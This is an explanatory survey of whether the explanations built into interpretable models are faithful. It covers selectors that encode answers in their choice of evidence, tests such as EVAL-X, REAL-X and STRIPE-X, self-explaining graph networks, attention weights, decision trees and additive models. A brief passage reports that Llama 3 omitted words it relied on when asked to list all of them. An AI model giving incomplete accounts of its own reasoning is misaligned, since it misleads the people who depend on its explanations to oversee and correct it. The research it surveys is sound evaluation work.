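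The better choice depends on what the concepts are for. The hybrid is better for someone who mainly wants the species and the option of giving hints, since it scores 73% to the independent model's 48%. But someone who must give the actual reasons for a decision can't rely on the hybrid's concepts alone, however well it responds to corrections. More concept labels would help in both cases, if the developer can afford them.

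The two sides are closer on design than their titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, an extra unnamed variable to hold whatever the concepts miss, so that the named scores can stay free of it. This is essentially a hybrid with their penalty on the named part. Parisini and colleagues accept side channels in principle, but warn that a model may rely on them so heavily that it becomes a black box again. A developer can check for this in any model whose head is a weighted sum by adding up the named and unnamed contributions separately. A display that read "10 points from named concepts, 25 from unnamed activations" would at least show the user how much of the answer the names leave out.

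## Can a model hide its answer in the evidence it selects?

In a select-then-predict model, a selector reads the whole input and keeps a small piece of it, such as a few words of a film review. A predictor then computes the answer from that piece alone. The selected words are the built-in explanation. The usual argument for trusting them is that the predictor received nothing else, so they must be the reason for its answer.

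The argument leaves out the selector, which has access to the whole input. When a developer trains the selector and predictor together, the selector can compute the answer and encode it in its choice of words. The predictor's answer then depends on the selection but may have nothing to do with what the selected words mean.

### A first word that means "positive"

Suppose the selector may keep one word per review, and training has settled on a simple code: the first word for a positive review and the last word for a negative one. (The reviews are invented.)

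| Review | Selected word | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The plot drags, but I loved every minute | The | Positive |
| The cast is superb, but I left early | early | Negative |
| Wonderful from start to finish | Wonderful | Positive |
| I wanted to like it, but it was awful | awful | Negative |

All four predictions are right, and the predictor used only the selected word each time, but it relied on the word's position, not on what the word was. If a tester replaces "Wonderful" with "Dreadful" after the selector has made its choice, the prediction is still "positive". The last two explanations look sensible only by luck, and a demonstration that showed just those two would convince most people.

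A selector could still signal its answer to the predictor even if the positions of the selected tokens were hidden. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a selector that keeps a full stop for every positive prediction and a comma for every negative one.

These codes look odd, but others can look like ordinary explanations. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives the example of the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great". A selector can use "not great" to predict that the review is negative and then select "terrible", because that word is the more reliable signal of a negative review. A user would find "negative, because of 'terrible'" convincing, although the word describes the reviewer's day.

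Puli and colleagues call all such explanations *encoding*. (The term has nothing to do with the encoder of an image model.) An explanation encodes if knowing which inputs the selector chose says more about the answer than the values of those inputs do:

P(answer | values, choice) ≠ P(answer | values)

If half of all reviews that begin with "The" are positive, seeing that first word leaves the chance of a positive review at 50%. Learning that the selector chose it raises the chance to 100%. The choice itself carries the extra information, much as a concept's score carries leaked information.

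### Why joint training favours the code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that training can actively reward such codes. INVASE, one of the systems they examined, adjusts the selector and predictor together to maximise, on average,

log(probability given to the correct answer) − λ × (number of selected inputs)

The second term keeps explanations short by subtracting λ for each selected input. Suppose λ = 0.1 and two models always assign probability 1 to the right answer, so the first term is log 1 = 0. A model that selects four informative words scores −0.4, while one that uses the first-word code scores −0.1, so training favors the code.

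Jethani and colleagues' proof covers tasks where the input fully determines the answer and has at least as many features as there are possible answers. In these tasks, the best-scoring model selects at most one feature. It may select none, since an empty selection can stand for one of the answers.

L2X, another jointly trained system, sets a fixed limit on the number of inputs instead of penalizing each one. Jethani and colleagues limited it to one pixel per image on MNIST's handwritten digits, and it still identified 96.0% of them. A single pixel contains very little information about the digit it belongs to. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the choice of pixel can convey 784 messages, and ten are enough to identify the digit.

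### A test with an evaluator that doesn't know the code

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator model, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had an even chance of being hidden. Because the pixels were hidden at random, their pattern carried no information about the digit. The researchers then gave EVAL-X only the pixels a selector had chosen. If those pixels contain real evidence, EVAL-X should identify the digit nearly as well as the selector's own predictor.

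Jethani and colleagues also proposed a change in training called REAL-X. Its predictor trains on data with inputs hidden at random, as EVAL-X does, and the selector learns to choose inputs that help this predictor. The predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it can't learn a code from them. (Independent training protects the head of a concept model in a similar way.) BASE-X, their control, has the same optimisation procedure and penalty for each selected input as REAL-X, but trains the selector and predictor together.

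| System | Training | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | Joint | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | Joint | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | Joint | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | Separate | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to chance. Part of that drop may come from the test, because EVAL-X trained on images with about half their pixels visible and almost never on one with a single visible pixel. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is better evidence, because the two differ mainly in whether the predictor learns from the selector's choices. EVAL-X was 30 points more accurate on REAL-X's selections than on BASE-X's, and REAL-X's own predictor was no less accurate than BASE-X's. Some of the gap may come from the penalty for each selected input, which was twice as high for BASE-X because Jethani and colleagues tuned it separately for each system.

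The pattern was similar on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart and guessing would be right about half the time. L2X's own predictor was 75.0% accurate, but EVAL-X reached only 54.0% on the same selections. REAL-X again did better than the jointly trained systems under EVAL-X. Two radiologists then ranked the four systems' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for the diagnosis, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for BASE-X and 3.57 for L2X.

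A good EVAL-X result doesn't prove faithfulness either. Hsia and colleagues built explanations for a film-review classifier that was 92.5% accurate. They used its predictions but no information about how it had reached them. For each review, they selected the words most typical of positive or negative reviews in the training data, depending on the classifier's prediction. With ten words per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7%, which is within the 10% drop they allow before counting an explanation as encoding. Such words can be real evidence about a review, so it isn't surprising that EVAL-X could use them.

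### Evidence that decides which other evidence matters

Joint training also tends to leave out evidence that determines which other evidence matters. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, images of the heart are the best guide to the outcome, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the right image and leave the value out of the explanation, because the choice of image already indicates whether troponin was abnormal. The clinician then sees a relevant image without the troponin result that made it relevant.

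In artificial data where one input decides which of the others matter, the three jointly trained systems selected that input in only 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the system and dataset. REAL-X selected it every time, but it also selected some irrelevant inputs.

But separate training doesn't always solve the problem. Puli and colleagues give an example with three fair coins, a, b and c. If c lands heads, the answer agrees with coin a 90% of the time, and if c lands tails, it agrees with coin b 90% of the time. If the explanation can show only one coin, a selector that shows whichever of a and b matters is encoding, because its choice reveals how c landed. When we know only that a is heads, the answer has a 70% chance of being heads. Knowing that the selector chose a, and hence that c is heads, raises this to 90%.

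EVAL-X can also score explanations by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer, where a score closer to zero is better. A perfect evaluator would give these scores:

| Explanation | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|
| Always coin c | −0.69 |
| Always coin a | −0.61 |
| Coin a or b, whichever matters | −0.44 |
| Coin c and whichever of a and b matters | −0.33 |

The two-coin explanation scores best and hides nothing. But if the developer allows only one coin, the encoding explanation scores best, so a selector trained to do well on this measure will learn it. Puli and colleagues observed this with REAL-X. When they let it select only one input on artificial data, it behaved like the encoding selector for at least 80% of examples. On pictures made of four patches, where the colour of one patch determined which animal photograph counted, it did so for every picture. It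 always showed the relevant animal photograph but never the colour patch.

REAL-X failed here because it could select only one input. Jethani and colleagues' experiment, where it succeeded, penalized each selected input but set no fixed maximum, so the selection could include the deciding input. A developer who wants a very short explanation may therefore force the model to encode its answer in the selection, even with separate training.

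Older tests such as ROAR can miss this problem. ROAR hides the selected inputs, trains a new model on the rest and gives the highest score if the rest is useless for prediction. In the coin example, hiding the one coin that matters makes the answer unpredictable, so the encoding explanation gets the highest score. Puli and colleagues' test, STRIPE-X, starts from the EVAL-X score and subtracts 20 times the information that the choice of inputs adds about the answer. In the coin example, the choice adds about 0.10, so the encoding explanation falls from −0.44 to about −2.5. That is well below "always coin c", whose score doesn't drop because its choice never varies.

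STRIPE-X needs one trained model to estimate the answer and another to estimate the selector's choice. Puli and colleagues warn that errors in these estimates can make a non-encoding explanation score poorly or an encoding one score well. They suggest training selectors to maximise STRIPE-X directly but did not try it.

They did find encoding in the explanations of Llama 3, a language model from 2024. Each review contained one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film, followed by a second sentence that was either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt asked the model to select every word it had relied on. In over 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, which was needed to tell which adjective applied. Llama 3 has no separate predictor that receives only the selected words, so this isn't a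 failure of joint training. The result shows that a model can leave out words it relied on even when the prompt asks for all of them.

### Graph networks compared with random selections

Select-then-predict designs are also common for graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. A graph neural network updates the numbers at each node several times, using those of its neighbours, and then makes a prediction. A self-explaining graph network also displays part of the graph, called a subgraph, as the reason for its prediction.

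*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compared these displays with random subgraphs of the same size. GISST scores each edge to select a subgraph. The other three models use prototypes and display the part of the graph that best matched them. The table shows the percentage of predictions that changed when the model received only the displayed subgraph (lower is better), with the figure for random subgraphs in brackets.

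| Dataset | GISST | PIGNN+P | PIGNN+T | ProtGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP (molecules) | 29% (21%) | 7% (20%) | 14% (22%) | 14% (23%) |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 31% (41%) | 26% (59%) | 40% (51%) | 10% (18%) |
| Ba2Motif (artificial) | 14% (32%) | 59% (50%) | 21% (57%) | – |
| BaMS (artificial) | 20% (27%) | 54% (54%) | 46% (56%) | – |

(ProtGNN was too inaccurate on the artificial graphs for a fair test.)

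The built-in explanation beat the random one in 11 of 14 comparisons, so these explanations usually contain some information about the model. But a sufficient explanation would score 0%, and most are far from that. The explanations did worse on the opposite test, which removes the displayed subgraph and keeps the rest. Removing the explanation changed more predictions than removing a random subgraph in only 7 of 14 comparisons, and sometimes the difference was only a point or two. PIGNN+P classified every Ba2Motif graph correctly, yet removing its explanations changed 1% of its predictions, while removing random subgraphs changed 50%.

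Christiansen and colleagues call their results preliminary, and some figures varied a lot between training runs. A model may also change its answer because a small fragment is unlike its training data. The random subgraphs partly control for this, since they are equally small.

Christiansen and colleagues suggest that the prototype models' explanation is faithful to the prototypes but loses accuracy when software translates it into nodes and edges, as happens with the boxes on bird photographs. Selecting models may have inaccurate explanations for another reason. Many of them give each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and pass the whole weighted graph to the predictor, but display only the edges with the highest weights, so the claim that the predictor received only the displayed edges is false.

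### The smallest subgraph that gives the same answer

In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) analyzed an ideal case for these networks, in which the selector either keeps or drops each edge, the whole model is always right, and the predictor would classify any graph correctly. The selector then doesn't need to encode the answer in the edges it keeps. Even so, they proved that several popular training objectives lead to what they call a *trivial explanation*: the smallest subgraph for which the model gives the same answer as for the full graph.

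That can be uninformative. For example, two models might classify networks of friends. One answers "yes" if at least two people are friends, and the other answers "yes" if everyone has a friend. If Ann, Ben and Cara are all friends with one another, both models answer "yes". Both also answer "yes" for Ann and Ben alone, so that single friendship is a trivial explanation for either model. Azzolin and colleagues proved that the two models have the same trivial explanations whenever they agree on the answer. A user therefore couldn't tell which model had produced such explanations, however many they saw.

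The second model's explanation isn't sufficient in the strict sense either. If Cara joins Ann and Ben but has no friends, the answer becomes "no", even though the displayed friendship is still there. A sufficient explanation would need two of the three friendships, so that everyone has at least one friend.

But trivial explanations work well when the answer depends on whether a pattern is present, such as a harmful chemical group in a molecule. Azzolin and colleagues proved that, when the pattern is present, every trivial explanation is also sufficient, meaning that adding back other parts of the molecule can't change the answer. Many of the tasks for which people build self-explaining graph networks are of this kind.

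Azzolin and colleagues also point out that a trivial explanation can get a faithfulness score of zero, because their score requires the prediction to change when the explanation is removed. If a molecule contains two harmful groups and the explanation shows only one, removing that one leaves the prediction unchanged. A score of zero seems too harsh, since the group shown is a good enough reason for the prediction. But the explanation would mislead a chemist who removed that group and expected the molecule to be safe.

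As a remedy, Azzolin and colleagues propose adding a second, readable part to the model to handle properties other than patterns of connections, such as how many nodes of a certain type a graph contains. The model learns whether to use one part or both. They report that it matched or outperformed standard self-explaining networks on three artificial and five real datasets.

### Explaining the explanation again

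If a subgraph contains the evidence for a prediction, a model that receives only that subgraph should select the same edges again. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* that all the main kinds of self-explaining graph network can fail this test. On graphs with a planted pattern, the pattern's edges mostly kept their scores, while the scores of some irrelevant edges changed.

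Tai and colleagues argue that the model has learned to recognise some edges from the nodes they join, but scores others mainly by their surroundings, which change on the second run. They also found that too much pressure for short explanations makes even the important edges unstable. In one network, accuracy stayed at around 95% to 97% under mild pressure but fell to 81% under the strongest.

They use the instability to correct the display. An edge's new score is

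score × (1 − η × change between runs)

with zero as the minimum, where η (eta) sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that scores 0.9 on the first run and 0.4 on the second drops to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, below an edge that scores 0.8 both times. The method needs no retraining, adds about 4% to 6% to the computing time, and improved explanations across several networks and datasets, according to Tai and colleagues.

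Stability doesn't rule out a code, though. A selector that signals "positive" by selecting a full stop could select the same full stop again when it is the only input. Also, if the prediction still comes from the original weights, the corrected display no longer shows exactly what the predictor received.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are a softer kind of selection because the model still reads every word. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that these weights are a poor guide to which words mattered to a prediction. In the recurrent text models they tested, the weights often agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction.

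Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the trained model fixed, although training adjusts all the parts to one another. They instead trained complete alternative models. When these models made similar predictions with different attention weights, those weights helped a simpler model less than the original weights did. They concluded that attention can carry information about the task, and that whether it counts as an explanation depends on what one requires of an explanation.

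Neither paper established that attention weights are faithful in general, and later results don't either. In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that developers can manipulate attention-based explanations. In tests by Hsia and colleagues on film reviews, deleting the 10% of words with the highest attention weights lowered a transformer's confidence by 18 percentage points, compared with 1 point for random words and 38 points for words chosen by LIME, a post-hoc method. The weights therefore gave some information about which words mattered to that model, but less than LIME did.

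## Are decision trees and additive models reliable explanations of themselves?

A decision tree or an additive model has no encoder, so a reader can follow the whole calculation from a patient's measurements to the prediction. The reader can still draw the wrong conclusions from it, because a tree may include conditions that made no difference to the prediction, and two equally accurate models may reach the same prediction by different calculations. A hospital that relies on a model can also send the wrong patients home, even when the model's calculation is fully visible.

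### Conditions that made no difference

Suppose a tree marks pneumonia patients as high-risk if they have a high fever or breathe fast. It checks for fever first, which gives three paths:

- high fever → high risk
- no high fever, fast breathing → high risk
- no high fever, no fast breathing → low risk

For a patient who breathes fast but has no high fever, the explanation is "no high fever, fast breathing, so high risk". But fast breathing alone is enough for a "high risk" result, since a high fever would also have led to "high risk". A doctor might wrongly think that the lack of a high fever contributed.

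Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call a path redundant if it tests a feature it doesn't need because the other features on the path already determine the answer. They proved that some redundancy is unavoidable. If any one of m conditions is enough for a "yes", every correct tree has a path that tests all m conditions even though one alone determines the answer.

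They also counted redundant paths in trees that two learning programs, IAI and ITI, built from 67 public datasets, and in trees published by other researchers.

| Trees | Redundant paths | Share of possible inputs that follow them |
|---|---|---|
| IAI, at most six tests deep | 32.1% on average | 20.1% on average |
| ITI | 46.9% on average | 37.7% on average |
| Four optimal sparse trees | 55% to 75% | 37% to 48% |
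| 24 examples from textbooks and papers | 11% to 80% | 2% to 75% |

Optimal sparse trees come from algorithms that search for the best small tree, specifically to make it interpretable. In one of them, a path tested five features although two were enough. The problem can be much larger in deep trees. One path had 40 tests, but five or six features settled the answer. (Some of the 40 probably tested the same feature again, so the ratio exaggerates the problem.)

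Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable if "interpretable" means having short explanations. But a tree path is always a sufficient explanation, whereas a prototype network's top ten prototypes usually aren't. Redundant conditions in a path mislead people about what would change the answer. For example, someone who was refused a loan might work on a condition that had no effect on the decision.

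Surplus tests are also easy to remove. Software compares the path with every path that leads to a different answer and, for each one, keeps at least one feature on which the two conflict. In the pneumonia tree, only one path leads to "low risk", and it differs from the fast-breathing path only in the breathing test, so the fever test is unnecessary. Removing surplus tests took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for IAI and 0.29 for ITI, so developers have little reason to display the raw path.

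But there may be several ways to shorten a path. For one path with ten tests, Izza and colleagues found 39 different explanations from which nothing more could be removed. If software displays only one of them, the user doesn't see that there were others to choose from.

### The same rule in two trees

If the pneumonia tree checked breathing first, it would give every patient the same answer as before. But the explanation for the patient who breathes fast would now have only one condition, and the explanation for patients who have a fever and breathe normally would include a surplus one.

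In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) point out that trees that make the same predictions can assign different importance to the same variable and respond differently to missing values. Most training methods return one of these trees arbitrarily. They propose rewriting the tree as a logical formula, in this case "high fever or fast breathing", which is the same whichever test comes first. If a patient is breathing fast but nobody has taken their temperature, the formula still gives an answer, while the tree that tests for fever first cannot get past that test.

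*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a quick way to check whether two trees are equivalent, meaning that they give the same answer for every input. The method examines each pair of paths, one from each tree, that lead to different answers. If no input could follow both paths in any of these pairs, the trees are equivalent.

### Who gets the credit in an additive model

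An additive model adds up a separate score for each feature:

total = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here f₀ is a constant, and every other f is a curve that a reader can look up on a graph. A weighted sum is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular modern version, builds its curves from many small decision trees during training. Each tree uses one feature and corrects some of the error left by the earlier trees. The model may also include interaction terms, which score two features together and appear as heatmaps.

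If two lab values, x₁ and x₂, are nearly always equal, the models 2·x₁ and x₁ + x₂ make nearly the same predictions. For a patient with a value of 3 on both, each model's total is 6, but all 6 points come from x₁ in the first model, while 3 come from each value in the second. Both explanations exactly describe their own model. The totals would differ for a patient with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0 (6 and 3), but if the training data contain no such patient, we can't use the data to tell which model is better.

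When features are correlated, chance can determine how training divides importance among them. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how this happens in ordinary boosted trees. When an early tree happens to use one of two correlated features, it removes part of the error that the other could have explained. A new random seed can therefore swap the two features' importance ranks while hardly changing accuracy. The paper measures importance with a post-hoc method, so this isn't direct evidence about EBMs. EBMs cycle through all the features in turn, which spreads importance more evenly, but that split also results from the training method and isn't determined by the data.

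Interaction terms allow scores to move between terms without changing any prediction. For example, a model can give 1 point for fever in the fever graph, or leave that graph flat and give the point in every fever cell of a fever-and-breathing heatmap. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) includes a pair of models like this, with the same total score but different scores in each term.

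*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) describes a procedure called purification, which removes this freedom by moving as much as possible from the heatmaps into the single-feature graphs. Suppose a heatmap gives 4 points to patients with both fever and fast breathing and 0 to everyone else, and all four combinations are equally common. After purification, the constant is 1, each symptom adds 1 point if present and subtracts 1 if absent, and the heatmap adds 1 when the symptoms match and subtracts 1 when they don't. A patient with both symptoms still gets 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and a patient with only a fever still gets 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0.

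The purified graphs are unique only for a given population. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes a version that weights each combination by how common it is in the data. The same model could therefore have different graphs at two hospitals with different patients, although its predictions would be identical.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about race

Models can also make different predictions and still be about equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, and researchers call the collection of nearly best models for a dataset its Rashomon set. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs point out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of that set.

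In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) show how much additive models can differ when trained on the same data. They used several algorithms to train models on the Broward County reoffending data, and four of the algorithms had almost the same ROC-AUC, between 74.2% and 74.5%. Race had a clear effect in a standard EBM and a strong one in a model made of smooth curves (splines). It had little or no effect in a sparse version of the EBM, which adds the most useful feature at each step. The length of a defendant's stay strongly raised the risk in the spline model but had no effect in FLAM, a model that favours flat curves.

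Even without using race, a sparse model can pick up the same pattern through features that correlate with it. The model's graphs wouldn't show this, so an auditor who saw only the sparse model might wrongly conclude that race plays no part. Sparsity can also make predictions less accurate for small groups. On census data about income, the sparse EBM's prediction error was 5% higher than the standard EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

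Chang and colleagues tested which algorithms recover the correct curves by generating artificial outcomes from known models. Each algorithm tended to do best on data generated by its own type of model. With splines, good accuracy was a less reliable sign of correct curves than with any other algorithm.

Statisticians usually show uncertainty by drawing a band around each curve. For EBMs, this has required training the model many times on resampled data, which is slow. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) offers a faster method that averages the trees instead of adding them up. These bands show how much a curve might change with new data, but not how it might differ if another algorithm were used.

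A more direct approach is to look at the whole set of good models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) reports that researchers can now list or represent this set for decision trees and some linear models. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) approximates it for sparse additive models. An expert can then choose a model whose risk curve never falls with age, for example, or check whether a sudden jump in one model also appears in other good models.

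How much this disagreement matters depends on the question. A model's graphs correctly show why it gave a particular score, but finding out whether race predicts reoffending requires looking at more than one model.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules found that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die.

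The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than average. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have taken away the treatment that made their risk low. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and worried about other patterns they couldn't see, so they chose logistic regression, a weighted sum, for use on patients.

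In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to these data with an additive model of 56 terms, trained and tested on 14,199 patients. Its ROC-AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and its graph again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma.

That graph is a faithful explanation, since the model does subtract points for asthma. It's also a good guide to outcomes for patients who receive the usual care. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) described the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The graph doesn't show what would happen to asthma patients without intensive care, and no test against past records could show this, because those patients nearly always received it.

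### Misleading columns and 4,456 terms

Even a simple model is hard to interpret when its inputs are unclear. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, which means that nobody measured it or that someone assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, yet the model's graph continues through that range. A blood test called BUN has the same problem. The model lowers the risk when BUN is 0, probably because the 0 reflects a doctor's judgment that the patient looked too healthy to need the test, rather than a measured blood value.

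Some inputs are the output of another process. If one input to a short scorecard is a neural network's score, the scorecard has the same problem as a concept model.

Size is another limit. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They showed the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients, rather than trying to go through the whole model.

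For one patient, the model predicted a 93% chance of returning to the hospital, compared with an average of 9%. The model's scores are in log-odds, and moving from 9% to 93% takes about 5 points. The six terms shown add up to 1.5, so they account for about 30% of the increase. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms can't fully explain the prediction. Four of the six count the patient's hospital stays, over the last 3, 6 and 12 months and over a lifetime. A reader might take these for four separate reasons, although they largely describe the same events.

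### Can people see the faults and correct them?

The usual reply is that people can at least see these faults and correct them. Caruana and colleagues could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. They expect other accurate models to learn similar patterns that nobody notices. This is a strong argument for preferring a readable model to a black box of similar accuracy, but it holds only if someone recognises the fault and knows how to repair it.

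People don't always recognise a dangerous pattern in a readable model. The 2015 model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason as with asthma. Researchers on the 1990s project had also used readable models and looked for dangerous patterns, but they had not recognised these two.

The algorithm also affects whether a model's graph reveals a problem in the data. In another set of intensive-care data, someone had filled in missing values of a lung measurement with the average, 332. Patients without a measurement were mostly healthier, so the EBM and FLAM graphs show a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332. The spline model smooths the drop away and distorts the curve around it, so a reader would find nothing suspicious.

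An EBM can also show faults that aren't there. On the same data, its risk curve for blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. But when they generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. The medical explanation may be right, but the dips are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

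Repairs are also uncertain. If many asthma patients also have a diagnosis of chronic lung disease, deleting the asthma term leaves part of asthma's false protective effect in the model. Retraining without the asthma column could make this worse, because Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature changes the graphs of features correlated with it. Redrawing the asthma graph requires the risk for untreated asthma patients, which the data don't contain, so it has to come from medical knowledge or other data. The test data can't confirm the repair either, because the asthma patients in the test data also received intensive care, and a model that correctly raised their risk would probably score worse.

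## What should be checked before relying on a built-in explanation?

Before testing anything, a hospital or bank team should write down what somebody will do differently because of the explanation. That determines which of the four claims (use, meaning, place and completeness) have to be true, and therefore which checks are worth running.

A bank that tells applicants why it refused them a loan needs to check use, meaning and completeness, because the notice must give the real reasons and not omit a main one. It doesn't need to check place, because a loan application has no image. A radiologist who uses a box to decide where to look again needs to check place above all. A developer tracing an error needs to check use and meaning but doesn't need a complete display, because the full set of scores is in the software. A doctor who has a minute to accept or reject a prediction needs all four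 to have been checked.

The team then has to turn each claim into a statement that a test could refute. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that claims about a model's workings be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For example, "The model looks at the nodule" is too vague to refute, so the team could replace it with "Blurring the nodule will at least halve the score, and blurring an equal area elsewhere will lower it by less than a tenth", which a single X-ray could refute.

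### Seven checks, from cheap to costly

A deployer can run most of these checks if it can feed inputs to the model and read the scores. Retraining with other seeds and planting a false cue require the training data and code, so the developer usually has to run those checks and share the results.

| Check | Claim tested | Procedure | What failure looks like | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
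| Reproduce the output | Use (in the head), completeness | Recalculate the prediction from the displayed scores and weights alone | The answer differs, or scores are missing | That the scores mean what their labels suggest |
| Change the evidence | Use, meaning, place | Alter what the display marks as important, then something it doesn't | The first change does little, or the second does a lot | What happens under changes nobody tried |
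| Compare with random explanations | The same, measured against chance | Repeat the changes with randomly chosen evidence of equal size | Random evidence does as well | That the explanation is good, only that it beats chance |
| Retrain with other seeds | None of the four, but whether the reason outlasts one training run | Train several copies and compare their explanations of the same cases | Equally accurate copies give different reasons for one answer | That the shared reason is sound, since all copies may use one shortcut |
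| Plant a false cue | Meaning, completeness | Train a copy on data with a known shortcut and read its explanations | The copy uses the shortcut and its explanations look normal | That a subtler cue would show up |
| Test on local data | Meaning | Have local experts label concepts or inspect prototype matches on the deployer's own cases | Scores and labels disagree, perhaps only for one group | That the score responds to the feature and not to something that accompanies it |
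| Have experts predict the output | Whether readers learn how the model behaves | Experts predict the model's answers with and without the explanation | The explanation doesn't improve their predictions | That the explanation is faithful |

Trying to reproduce the model's output from the displayed explanation takes an afternoon, and a surprising number of displays fail this check. A display that shows only ten of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes fails, as does one that shows six terms of a 4,456-term additive model. A single ProtoTree path also fails when the software has computed the soft version of the tree.

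### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

Researchers use several formulas to summarise what happens when they change the evidence. Here, s(x) is the score the model gives its predicted class on input x, and R is the set of features the explanation marks as important.

- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept). Lower is better, because the displayed features should support the prediction on their own.
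- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed). Higher is better, because the prediction should suffer without them.
- Infidelity = the average, over many changes I, of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])². Lower is better.

In the last formula, φ lists the importance that the explanation gives each feature. The predicted change in the score is φ·I, which multiplies each importance by the size of that feature's change and adds up the results. The square brackets contain the observed change. Infidelity is therefore an averaged, squared version of the agreement test from Guide Labs.

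Shanklin and colleagues prove that these three scores can contradict one another, using a model with four features, A to D. With all four present the score is 20. (Dividing everything by 20 turns the scores into probabilities.)

| Removed | Score | Kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Only A and B | 1 |
| B | 17 | Only B and C | 7 |
| C | 18 | Only C and D | 6 |
| D | 19 | Only A and D | 5 |

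Three explanations of this prediction assign different importance to the features. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only each explanation's top two features, and infidelity is measured here by removing one feature at a time.

| Top two features | Importance of A, B, C, D | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
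| B and C | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C and D | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Which explanation ranks best depends on the score used. Infidelity, for example, ranks the explanation led by A and B above the one led by B and C, while sufficiency ranks them the other way round. The explanation led by A and B exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, such as the 12-point drop from removing A or the 3-point drop from removing B. But A and B alone support only 1 point out of 20, so they are far from sufficient.

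Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices that every score contains:

- *Comparisons*: which altered inputs to try. If the infidelity test had removed C and D together, the explanation led by A and B would have predicted a drop of 2 + 1 = 3. The real drop is 19.
- *Assessment*: what counts as a good response from the model. Comprehensiveness rewards a large drop after removing the evidence, and infidelity rewards a drop of the predicted size.
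- *Aggregation*: how to combine many comparisons into one number. Most scores take an average, but some take a correlation, which would be perfect even if every importance value were ten times too large.

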